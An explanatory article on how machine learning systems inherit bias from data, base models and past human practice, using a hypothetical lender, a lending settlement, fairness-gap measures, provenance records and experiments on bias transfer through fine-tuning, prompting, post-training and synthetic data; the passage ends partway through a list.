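# Inherited bias in deployed machine learning systems and the tracking of its origins

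## What inherited bias is and what a provenance record contains

*Inherited bias* is a systematic disadvantage to a group that a machine learning system carries over from earlier data, an earlier model or an earlier human practice. To build a system that predicts which loan applicants will repay, a developer supplies past cases, and an algorithm fits a model to the patterns in them, instead of the developer writing out a rule. Banks, hospitals and employers use such models in decisions about people. Many of the past cases come from institutions that treated some groups worse than others, and a model that fits those cases well can continue that treatment long after the staff responsible have left.

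For fifteen years, loan officers at a hypothetical consumer lender approved or declined applications by hand. The lender then bought a *base model*, which a vendor had trained on a large collection of financial documents, and adapted it with 200,000 of the officers' past decisions. The adapted model now scores every new application, and each January the lender updates it with the previous year's decisions.

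*Training* adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs match the recorded answers in the examples, called *labels*, as closely as the method allows. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a base model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, which produces a *derived model*. *Deployment* is the use of a model on live cases. *Retraining* repeats the training on newer data to produce a replacement for the deployed version. The choice of label determines what the model predicts. The lender trained on its officers' decisions, so its model predicts what an officer would have decided. The lender can later use a different label, whether the borrower repaid, to judge the decisions.

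### Three routes into the lender's model

Bias can enter through the data, through the purchased model, or through the officers' practice.

Bias can enter by the data route when application files describe one group less completely than another, or include a feature that stands in for group membership. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, give the example of an address. If people of one race live in one area, a model that uses addresses can treat them differently even without race among its inputs. Researchers call this the red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods.

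The base model has learned associations from the vendor's documents. If those documents mentioned certain occupations or districts mostly in connection with default, the model may rate applications that mention them as risky even before the lender adds any of its own decisions. The lender has never seen the documents and cannot check them for such patterns.

Officers' past practices enter the training data through the labels. If officers asked one group for more paperwork and declined people at the first missing page, the 200,000 decisions reflect that practice. Retraining then extends it, because each year's automated decisions become part of the next year's training data. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data later used to judge or retrain it.

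A real case resembles the invented one. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reported a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the office describes underwriters who could override model recommendations until 2018, with no written policy for exceptions and no practice for recording them. It alleges that Earnest later designed a model for new student loans, in part or in whole, to replicate the decisions of its earlier refinancing business. It also alleges that until September 2017 the refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average default rate of their college, a bias of the data kind that penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denies the allegations and settled without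 admitting them, so the case shows how a regulator thinks the practice route works but does not prove that it happened here.

### Bias in the records and bias from the fitting

The fairness literature calls bias in historical records *negative legacy*, which Kamishima and colleagues define as unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. For example, a bank that refuses minority applicants without assessing them will have few records of them, while a bank that assesses them and unfairly rejects them will have plenty of records with wrong labels. Both faults are hard to find from the training data alone, and Kamishima and colleagues think correcting them requires outside information, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases. A large part of the reason for keeping records of origin is that the decision file alone does not show how the bank's officers worked.

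An algorithm can also add bias that the records do not contain, which is called *underestimation*. Kamishima and colleagues trace it to the finite size of the training set, which leaves rare patterns poorly learned. Their example, from earlier work by Calders and Verwer, uses census records in which about 30% of men but only 11% of women had a high income, a gap of 0.19. A simple classifier trained on those records predicted high income with a gap of about 0.34 when gender was an input and 0.28 when it was removed. Unequal incomes account for 0.19 of each gap. The rest arose during training, because algorithms that favor simple general patterns tend to discard infrequent ones, and women with high incomes were the smallest category in the data.

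Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, put underestimation down to *underfitting*, the failure of a model to capture patterns that are present in its training data. They measure it with a ratio:

underestimation score = (share of the minority group that the model predicts will get the good outcome) ÷ (share of the minority group that actually has it in the data)

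If the lender's officers approved 40% of group B and the model approves 32% of the same applicants, the score is 0.8. To see what lowers it, Blanzeisky and Cunningham generated 5,000 artificial university applicants, half of them in a disadvantaged group. They trained seven common types of classifier on 70% of the applicants and repeated each experiment twenty times. Underestimation grew as they added noise to the inputs. In the four classifiers where they could test it, underestimation also grew with stronger regularization, a standard setting that keeps a model simple to stop it memorising its examples. It was worst where good outcomes were rare and the disadvantaged group had few of them. Artificial data can show that the mechanism exists and what makes it worse, but not how often it matters in a working lender's model.

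A score of 1 does not show that a model is fair, as Blanzeisky and Cunningham point out. A model that copied prejudiced officers perfectly would score 1. The boundary between the two kinds of bias also changes over time. If underfitting adds a shortfall this year, that shortfall will be in the approval records by January, and models retrained after that will inherit it.

*Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Schelter and Stoyanovich, 2020) draws a similar distinction, using categories that Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed in 1996. *Pre-existing* bias originates in society, *technical* bias arises from the operation of the system, and *emergent* bias arises in the context of use. Schelter and Stoyanovich argue that developers can measure technical bias and look for its cause, but that nobody can scientifically verify pre-existing bias, because calling a pattern in society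 a bias depends on a belief about how society ought to be. That seems right for questions such as whether unequal incomes should count against applicants. It seems too strong for the officers' decisions, because whether they declined people who would have repaid is a factual matter, even if the facts are hard to get.

### Measuring a fairness gap

A *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups in a stated measure, and the choice of measure can decide which group appears worse off. Let G be an applicant's group, let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, let Ŷ = 1 if the model approves the loan, and let R be the model's estimate of the probability of repayment. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sets out the quantities behind three common gaps. With a vertical bar for "given", they are:

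- Selection-rate gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)
- True-positive-rate gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)
- Calibration gap at score r: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) − P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B)

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model approves. The true positive rate is the share approved among applicants who would repay. A score is *calibrated* for a group if, among members with a score of r, a fraction r repay. "Positive" means repayment here, but many credit models treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

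Suppose the lender's model decides 200 applications, and that somebody knows who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay and approved | 60 | 45 |
| Would not repay and approved | 4 | 5 |
| Selection rate | 64/100 = 64% | 50/100 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 60/80 = 75% | 45/50 = 90% |

Group A's selection rate is 14 percentage points higher than group B's. Group B's rate is 78% of group A's, below the four-fifths threshold in the common "80% rule" for disparate impact. However, group B's true positive rate is 15 points higher than group A's. A critic who cites approval rates and a lender who cites true positive rates would both be using correct figures. The two measures favour different groups because the share of members who would repay differs between the groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that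 in this situation even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for the two groups.

The least reliable row in the table is "would repay", which is an estimate for declined applicants because the lender never lends to them. Suppose 20 of the declined applicants in group B would have repaid, contrary to the estimate. Group B then has 70 good applicants, of whom the model approved 45, so its true positive rate is 64%. The gap is now 11 points in favour of group A, even though no decision has changed.

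*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two possible explanations for a difference in recorded repayment between men and women. With *historical bias*, the difference is real and results from structural discrimination, such as lower incomes. With *measurement bias*, the labels misstate who repays. The two require different remedies, but a lender cannot tell from the numbers alone which explanation is correct. In the paper's lending scenario, two methods fully removed the measurement bias: leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model, and adjusting the model's decisions afterwards so that approval rates match. Leaving the attribute out did much less in the census example, where other features contained the information about gender.

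Calibration is a separate criterion, which requires a given score to mean the same thing for each group. If 80% of group A's applicants with a score of 0.80 repay, and 85% of group B's do, the model overstates the risk of lending to group B, and those borrowers will probably pay too much interest. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. They first compared profits, reasoning that accurate pricing should make loans to different groups about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers; loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. A deliberate policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans cannot explain the lower returns on loans to Black and male borrowers, because the lender's own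 profit targets for those groups were among the highest.

The more likely explanation is miscalibration, with risk estimated too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues tested a model they trained on the same inputs, and their finding about the platform's model is therefore indirect. They also explain that a ratio of approval rates is a poor guide by itself, because a low ratio may reflect either discrimination or real differences in creditworthiness.

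### Lineage and provenance

A measured gap is a fact about decisions. Tracing it back takes facts about the system's parts. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define *lineage* as the record of a data element's sources, transformations and destinations. *Provenance* is wider. It includes the lineage and adds who created the data, under what authority, with what rights attached, and who has held it since. Machine learning lengthens the list of things to record, because a prediction also depends on feature definitions, training settings, model versions and the configuration in use. For the invented lender, a reasonably full record would look something like this:

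| Part | Lineage | What provenance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased base model | Exact version; the fine-tuning runs that used it | Vendor, licence, the vendor's account of its training documents and intended uses |
| Officers' decisions | Source files, dates, rows dropped, missing values filled in | Which branches and officers decided, under which lending policy |
| Fine-tuning run | Input files, code version, settings, resulting model | Who ran it and who approved the result |
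| Deployed model | Dates in use; the decisions it produced | Who is responsible for it, and for which products |

Negative legacy would appear in the right-hand column. Lineage can show that the training file came from the branch database and lost 3,000 incomplete rows on the way, but only provenance can show that one branch had a policy of discouraging certain applicants until 2016.

A *decision log* complements both. The lender records the input, model version and output at the time of each decision, and adds the outcome later. The Earnest settlement calls for a model inventory and something close to a decision log. The inventory must list each underwriting model's training algorithm, training and test data, parameters, dates in use and fair-lending test results. For each application, the company must keep the inputs, the prediction, how the prediction entered the decision, the decision,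 the price and any later default. For the invented lender, the inventory would cover the officers' decisions, but it is unclear whether it would cover the vendor's documents behind the base model. Neither list includes the applicant's race or sex. US law bars lenders from collecting such characteristics, as Coots and colleagues explain, and the platform they studied had to estimate them from borrowers' names. An otherwise complete log may therefore lack the data needed to measure a fairness gap.

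### Three questions that evidence has to answer

Discussions of inherited bias tend to merge three questions:

- **Disparity.** Is there a fairness gap in the decisions the system makes now?
- **Origin.** Which data, models and practices went into the system?
- **Cause.** Which of those parts produced the gap?

Suppose the lender measures its selection rates this March and finds the 14-point gap in the table. Even if the measurement is sound, the gap could come from harsh officers, a skewed base model, underfitting, or a change in who applies. Schelter and Stoyanovich describe a data scientist with the same problem. Her model, which flags patients at risk of complications, is less accurate for middle-aged women, and she does not know why, although she wrote every step of the program herself. One possible cause is a routine step that fills in missing values with the most common one. If there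 are about as many men as women but women leave the gender field blank more often, "male" is the most common recorded value, and the step fills every blank with "male". A lineage record would list the step but would not show how much of the inaccuracy it caused.

Knowing the origins also leaves the other two questions open. The lender might discover that its base model came from a vendor with a poor reputation, even though fine-tuning had overwritten the relevant associations and the deployed model showed no measurable gap. *PROV-DM* (2013), the standard provenance vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, allows for this. It gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The paint was part of the activity, but the painting does not derive from it. Derivation requires some influence as well as a chain of use and production, and W3C does not specify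 how to establish that influence.

Establishing where the gap came from requires a comparison. The lender could fine-tune a different base model on the same decisions, or the same base model on decisions that a review panel had corrected, and see whether the gap changes. Even then, the comparison may not identify a single source. If the base model and the officers' decisions both penalise the same neighbourhoods, replacing only one of them might leave most of the gap in place. A finding about last year's model also does not establish that this year's retrained version has the same gap, or any gap at all.

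Bias can also have a cause that is not on the list of origins. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender to the risk model would correct both its miscalibration and the resulting profit gaps, although fair-lending law forbids lenders from doing this. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores for a group only when the inputs reveal who belongs to it. On this account, at least part of the platform's disparity came from information the model lacked, and a search through its sources for a prejudiced dataset could have missed this cause.

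## Experiments on bias carried over in a pre-trained model

Of the three routes by which bias can enter the lender's system, researchers can test the purchased base model most cleanly. They can plant a bias in one of two otherwise identical base models, adapt both with the same data, and compare the results. The lender usually cannot make this comparison. Researchers call the first, general stage of training *pre-training*, and the survival of a base model's bias in a derived model *bias transfer*.

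Experiments appear to disagree about how much bias carries over from pre-training. In 2022, tests on image classifiers showed biases surviving fine-tuning, sometimes even after careful balancing of the new data, while tests on language models traced most of the final bias to the fine-tuning data. Much of the disagreement, though not all, comes from differences in how much of the model the adaptation changed, what the new data contained, and how each group measured bias.

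### Why fine-tuning can leave a weight unchanged

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start from a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, p. After each training example, the algorithm adjusts the weights:

new w = w − η(p − y)x

Here w is the list of weights, x the example's feature values, y its label (1 or 0) and η a small step size. Since η(p − y) is a single number, the adjustment is a multiple of x. If a feature is zero in an example, its weight does not change.

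Suppose the lender's base model uses two features: income, and an indicator that is 1 if the application mentions a certain district and 0 otherwise. Pre-training left them with weights of 0.5 and −2. The lender fine-tunes on past applicants, none of whom came from the district. For an approved applicant with x = (1, 0), the model predicts an approval probability of 0.62, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to 0.54 and −2. Further examples might raise the first weight to 1.5, but the second will still be −2. If the lender then opens a branch in the district, an applicant there with x = (1, 1) gets an approval probability of 38%, against 82% for an otherwise identical applicant elsewhere. If the lender had trained from scratch with both weights starting at zero, the second would have stayed at zero and both applicants would have got 82%.

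The same argument applies to less obvious cases. The total change in the weights is a sum of multiples of the target inputs, so it lies in their *span*. With fewer examples than features, the span cannot cover every direction. If two features always take the same value in the target data, fine-tuning changes both weights by the same amount and preserves any difference between them in the base model. The lender's own data would not reveal this bias, because a bias in a direction that fine-tuning cannot change has no effect on predictions for those data.

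*Weight decay*, a common form of regularization, would alter the result. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so weights that the data do not support gradually shrink toward zero. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.01, the multiplier is 0.999, and 1,000 steps would shrink the district weight from −2 to about −0.74. The applicant's probability would rise to 68%, still short of 82%. Weight decay can have little effect when fine-tuning is short and the decay is weak. One of Salman and colleagues' experiments ran for about 100 steps, with settings that would shrink a weight in a linear model by less than 0.1% if the data did not affect it.

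The argument is exact only for linear models. In a deep network, each layer computes features from the previous layer's output, so adjusting an early layer on one kind of input can change the response to inputs that are absent from the target data. Whether a bias survives in a deep network is therefore an empirical question.

### Planted and natural biases in image classifiers

Salman and colleagues first planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and pre-training networks on the altered collection. They then adapted the networks to other image collections that contained no squares, and measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified picture made the classification wrong. Networks pre-trained on the unaltered photographs served as the control.

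Salman and colleagues adapted the networks in two ways. They either replaced and retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, and froze the rest, or they retrained every layer. With both methods, the square caused more errors than it did in the control networks, though the effect was weaker when they retrained every layer. Freezing unsurprisingly preserves the bias, since the frozen layers learned to detect squares. The result for full retraining is less certain, because the main experiments used a single network design, ResNet-18, and the other designs they tried seemed more robust when they retrained every layer.

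Marking more of the dogs made the base model, but not the derived model, more sensitive to the square. The strength of a bias in a base model may therefore be a poor guide to how much of it a buyer will inherit.

Yellow squares are artificial, so the next two tests used ordinary features. In one, the base model learned to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned it on 970 pictures without people, and it remained highly sensitive to their presence. In the other, the base model learned to classify faces as young or old from 4,000 faces of young women, 1,000 of young men, 4,000 of old men and 1,000 of old women. It came to associate men with "old" and women with "young". The association persisted after fine-tuning on 10,000 faces of women, half of them young, and after fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women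 in both age classes.

The final tests used naturally occurring biases, not planted or amplified ones. Models trained on ImageNet tend to answer "chain-link fence" for pictures containing a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" for pictures containing a yellow disc. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, none of which is a fence or a ball. When they added the chain-like pattern to the test pictures, the fine-tuned model's answers were concentrated in particular classes, while those of a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 remained almost evenly spread. Adding a hat, which ImageNet models associate with cowboy hats, had a similar effect. Both models had trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, so the comparison identifies pre-training as the source of the bias.

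| Bias in the base model | Target data | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Bias remained | Bias remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares spread at random across classes | Part of the bias remained | Bias removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Men "old", women "young" | Women only, balanced by age | Bias remained | Bias remained |
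| Men "old", women "young" | Both sexes, balanced by age | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Fence, tennis ball and hat patterns | CIFAR-10 | Bias remained | Bias remained |

Balancing the target data worked completely only when the new data contained the square in every class and the whole network could change. It failed for age and gender even with full retraining, possibly because a square is an isolated pattern, while the visual signs of age and sex overlap, so a network cannot easily discard one and keep the other. When Salman and colleagues changed the mix of men and women, the derived models shifted between greater sensitivity to men and greater sensitivity to women, but the models with a biased base were always more sensitive to gender than the controls.

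Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They too found that fine-tuned vision models can inherit bias, both from misleading correlations and from the underrepresentation of a group. But they could correct it with fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data, often with negligible loss of performance. This agrees with the yellow-square result but is harder to reconcile with the result on faces. Equal numbers are only one way to compose a dataset, though, so their failure does not show that every other way would fail.

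### Language models and their fine-tuning data

In an early study of language models, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found that reducing the bias in a base model once can benefit the models derived from it. They first trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". Then they fine-tuned it again on fresh examples without the penalty. On a set of test sentences, their measure of unequal false alarms across group names was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for a model trained without the penalty in both stages. Applying the penalty during the final training lowered the score further, to 4.8.

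In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies, using over 400,000 biographies across 28 occupations, and to flag toxic comments, using just under 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. For the biographies, they measured *upstream* bias, the bias in the base model, by how strongly it associated "he" or "she" with each occupation. They measured *downstream* bias, the bias in the fine-tuned model, by the ratio of true positive rates for biographies with each pronoun.

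Changing the base model had little effect on bias in the final one. Steed and colleagues added random noise to the base model's word representations, applied a standard method for removing bias from them, and in one condition replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones. Even without pre-training, the pattern of downstream bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with that of the normal model. At every strength of bias removal, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the median bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay".

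To find out what did explain the gaps, they fitted a regression. In simplified form:

log(true-positive-rate ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (upstream bias) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies in the occupation) + controls

A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Reducing the base model's pronoun gap by 0.3, the reduction the bias-removal method achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. On this evidence, the fine-tuning data account for most of the downstream bias.

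However, the regression does not show that changing the share of "she" biographies would change the bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the gaps in the pre-trained model hardly changed. They regard the share as a proxy for subtler differences in how people write about men and women, which balancing the pronouns does not remove.

The best clue to the source of the bias comes from an experiment on the toxicity data, in which Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned the identity terms they were studying. A model without pre-training then lost its usual pattern of bias, but the pre-trained model, RoBERTa, kept a pattern that had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. RoBERTa had presumably already learned from the web that "gay" often appears in abuse. Yet a small number of mentions in the fine-tuning data was enough to give the model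 without pre-training the same biases. Either source could therefore produce the bias alone, so the paper does not show that pre-training is irrelevant.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this work with BERT, a small early language model. They also found that the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias and that balancing pronouns did not help. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" or "she". This reduced the gap in every occupation for the normal pre-trained model. Their title overstates the case a little, since they used the base model's associations to find the words to delete.

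### Bias in prompted models

By 2024 many developers had stopped fine-tuning for each task. Instead, they gave a large language model a *prompt*, a written instruction sometimes accompanied by a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested four such models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on 3,160 sentences. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to say which person the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

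They measured this twice, once while the model continued the text and once while it answered a multiple-choice prompt. Across occupations, the two sets of gaps correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. When they asked the model to promote gender equality, or to embrace misogyny, the correlations were still at least 0.92.

These correlations can easily mislead because they compare the pattern of the gaps and ignore their size. If four occupations have gaps of 40, 20, −20 and −40 points, and a prompt halves all of them, the correlation is still 1. Something like this happened in the largest model, Llama 3 70B, where a simple prompt cut the average gap from 22 points to 10 but left the stereotypes in the same order. Developers had also already fine-tuned the "pre-trained" models to follow instructions, so the experiment compares each fine-tuned model with itself under two forms of questioning.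 It shows that prompting does little to change which occupations a model treats as male or female, but it cannot show whether the bias came from pre-training.

### How far the results conflict

Part of the difference comes from the method of adaptation. A prompt changes no weights, retraining the last layer changes a few, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. In the yellow-square tests, more of the bias survived when less of the network could change, and the strong persistence under prompting fits that trend. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, so the base model should have had less influence on their results. The face test fits the trend less well, because the association between age and gender survived full retraining on balanced data.

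The target data also differed in size and coverage. Salman and colleagues used fewer than a thousand pictures of cats and dogs, with no people in them, so the pictures provided no training signal to change the model's response to people. Steed and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of biographies, which included both pronouns throughout and contained a bias of their own. The span argument suggests that coverage matters more than size, since even a million applications from outside the district would not change the district weight. But the studies also differ in models, tasks and media, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of size and coverage.

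The two studies also measured bias differently. Steed and colleagues used one test for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model, so a weak relationship between the two could partly reflect the mismatch. Mackraz and colleagues used the same measure for both, which makes a high correlation more likely. Steed and colleagues still found that upstream and downstream bias were correlated, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments, before they accounted for the fine-tuning data, which a prompted model does not have.

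The clearest remaining conflict is between Jin and colleagues and Steed and colleagues, who both tested occupation prediction with RoBERTa but disagreed about whether treating the base model helps. Jin and colleagues retrained the model on a related task, while Steed and colleagues used a very different bias-removal method that subtracts a direction from the representations of words. Retraining may affect associations that the subtraction misses, and Steed and colleagues regard the two sets of results as compatible.

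The invented lender has 200,000 past decisions, so its situation is mostly like the one Steed and colleagues studied. For applicants of the kinds its officers saw often, the officers' practices probably matter more than the vendor's documents. For kinds they rarely or never saw, the situation is closer to the dog-and-cat test, and the base model's associations may carry over unchanged.

### Tests on newer, instruction-tuned models

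Developers have moved on from RoBERTa and BERT, and from the sequence of one base model and one round of fine-tuning. They now put a language model through *post-training*, which includes *instruction tuning* on example requests and answers, before a customer like the lender receives it. Researchers have therefore begun to ask which of these stages a bias comes from.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which the 2024 study had not done. The average gender gap fell from 41 to 34 points in Mistral 7B and from 31 to 29 in Falcon 40B, but the pattern across occupations barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The correlation between unprompted and prompted bias was as high as 0.98 for age and as low as 0.42 for nationality. Prompts designed to remove bias gave inconsistent results. The best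 established method cut Llama 3 8B's average gap from about 27 points to 6, but left the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon almost intact. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the correlation is causal.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to establishing cause. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating every combination three times with different random seeds. The biases of the resulting models grouped more closely by base model than by instruction dataset. On a standard measure of how well separated groups are, where 1 is the maximum and 0 means overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so the base model's influence was larger but far from overwhelming. OLMo and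 T5 also differ in design, so that influence may not come from pre-training data alone. The 32 biases tested were mostly errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality", rather than biases that disadvantage a group.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied social stereotypes in over 780 snapshots of models at different points in training. They measured how often a model found a stereotyped sentence more probable than a matching sentence that reversed the stereotype. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this preference rose most steeply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language ability, and then levelled off. The preference also tended to be stronger for sentences whose stereotyped wording was more common in the pre-training text. Changing the pre-training data had no consistent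 effect. For example, leaving out text from Reddit moved the gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks, but the race scores moved in one direction on one benchmark and in the opposite direction on the other.

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three small models before and after post-training. They disrupted the words that named a group, which weakened the stereotyped preference, and then restored the model's internal signals piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. In the post-trained model, signals copied from the base model restored the preference about as well as the model's own signals did. This is good evidence that post-training left the underlying representation in place, though the strength of the preference changed by −9% to +14% for stereotypes about professions, depending on the model.

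Their conclusion, that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, goes further than the evidence. The tests measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and Steed and colleagues' work suggests that such measures may be a poor guide to decisions. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had models write about people whose gender the prompt did not state. Post-training again changed the overall level, making the models more likely to assume a woman across occupations, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

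Experiments on hiring decisions gave different results. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten recent models, each in its base and post-trained versions, to choose which of two applicants to interview. They varied the names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age. Post-training lowered the rate at which models chose older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. Snapshots of one model, Olmo, suggested that the age bias arose during training on example answers. But two models whose base versions disfavoured Black applicants by about 7 points showed almost no race gap after post-training.

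The new age gap calls for some caution because base models are not very good at this task. Qualifications explained 9% of the variation in their choices, against 17% after post-training. A bias may not be visible when a model chooses partly at random, then show up once it chooses more consistently. But the base versions' race gaps were quite visible, so randomness probably does not fully explain the new age gap. At the least, post-training can add or remove a gap in decisions even if it leaves most of the model's stereotypes unchanged.

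The dispute about where to intervene has also changed since 2022. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports experiments in which removing gender stereotypes from a model before use was associated with fairer downstream decisions in many settings, often with further gains when developers also corrected for bias in the task itself. However, a lower stereotype score did not reliably mean a smaller fairness gap, so a vendor could report a real improvement in its base model without telling the lender much about the effect on loans.

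All of these comparisons require access to a model's earlier versions. Bone and colleagues could include only models whose developers had released both the base and the post-trained weights, and the largest had 35 billion parameters. If the lender's vendor supplies only the post-trained version, the lender can still measure a gap before and after its own fine-tuning, but it cannot tell whether the part already present in the vendor's model came from pre-training or post-training.

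## Experiments on bias carried over in machine-generated training data

A model can also pass on bias to another model without sharing its weights. Suppose the lender has only a few hundred past applications from one district and asks a language model to write 20,000 more for its training file. Researchers call such machine-written examples *synthetic data*. Developers also use *distillation*, in which a *student* model learns to imitate the outputs of a *teacher* model. Either way, the new model learns partly from the older model's associations with the people it describes.

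Experiments on bias passed on through machine-generated training data have used biographies, salary advice and lists of numbers, but not loan files. The generated text in some of these experiments contains bias that a reader could find, while in others it shows no visible trace of what the student model learns from it.

### Mixing real and generated examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had the language model Llama 3.1 8B write biased examples, then fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of those examples and real ones. They varied the proportions:

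bias ratio = (number of biased generated examples) ÷ (number of all training examples)

The share of model-written training data was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The gender experiments used 3,600 biographies, so at 20% the model had written 720 of them. The culture experiments used 2,833 answers to questions about politics, religion and similar topics, and covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. Six types of prompt produced different kinds of bias. Some asked for direct comparisons between groups, for example, while others only implied a group through a person's name. For the biographies, a seventh, "neutral" type gave no gender cues.

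| Task | Effect of adding generated data |
|---|---|
| Naming the profession in a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both sexes, but men gained more |
| Recommending whom to hire | Spanish candidates chosen more often, Arabic candidates less often |
| Detecting misogyny, homophobia and similar content | Worse, even at low ratios |
| Detecting hate speech and other less closely related content | Generally better at ratios of 10% and 20% |
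| Writing stories | More negative adjectives for Arabic culture at high ratios, fewer for Spanish culture |

The distinction between the two detection tasks is debatable, because Li and colleagues count hate speech in general as only indirectly related to cultural bias. Still, a developer who tested only the indirectly related tasks would have concluded that the generated data helped.

The neutral prompt produced the widest disparities in hiring, so a model evidently does not need a biased instruction to write data that widen a gap. But the bias ratio is also the share of machine-written text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of biased content from the effect of other peculiarities of generated text.

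Li and colleagues then repeated the process over several rounds, each time mixing new real biographies with ones generated from the neutral prompt. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the share of Arabic candidates kept falling. Accuracy at naming professions eventually declined for all groups, including those that had gained at first.

A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, had the opposite result. Li and colleagues started with 89,600 real biographies and replaced half of them with biased generated ones. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model recommended more women for hiring. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's fairness training had made the model favour underrepresented groups and that the generated data reinforced this. They did not test this explanation, and the dataset was about 25 times larger than in the smaller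 experiment, so the change of model may not be the only cause of the reversal. Knowing that a file contains synthetic applications would therefore not be enough for the lender to predict which group they disadvantage.

To explain the harm, Li and colleagues point to three mismatches, which they present as a conjecture:

- **Values.** The model's answers to questions about values differed from those of real respondents, and differed more for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones.
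- **Groups.** Under the neutral prompt, the model wrote unequal numbers of male and female biographies.
- **Distributions.** The model's internal representations of generated and real text usually formed separate clusters.

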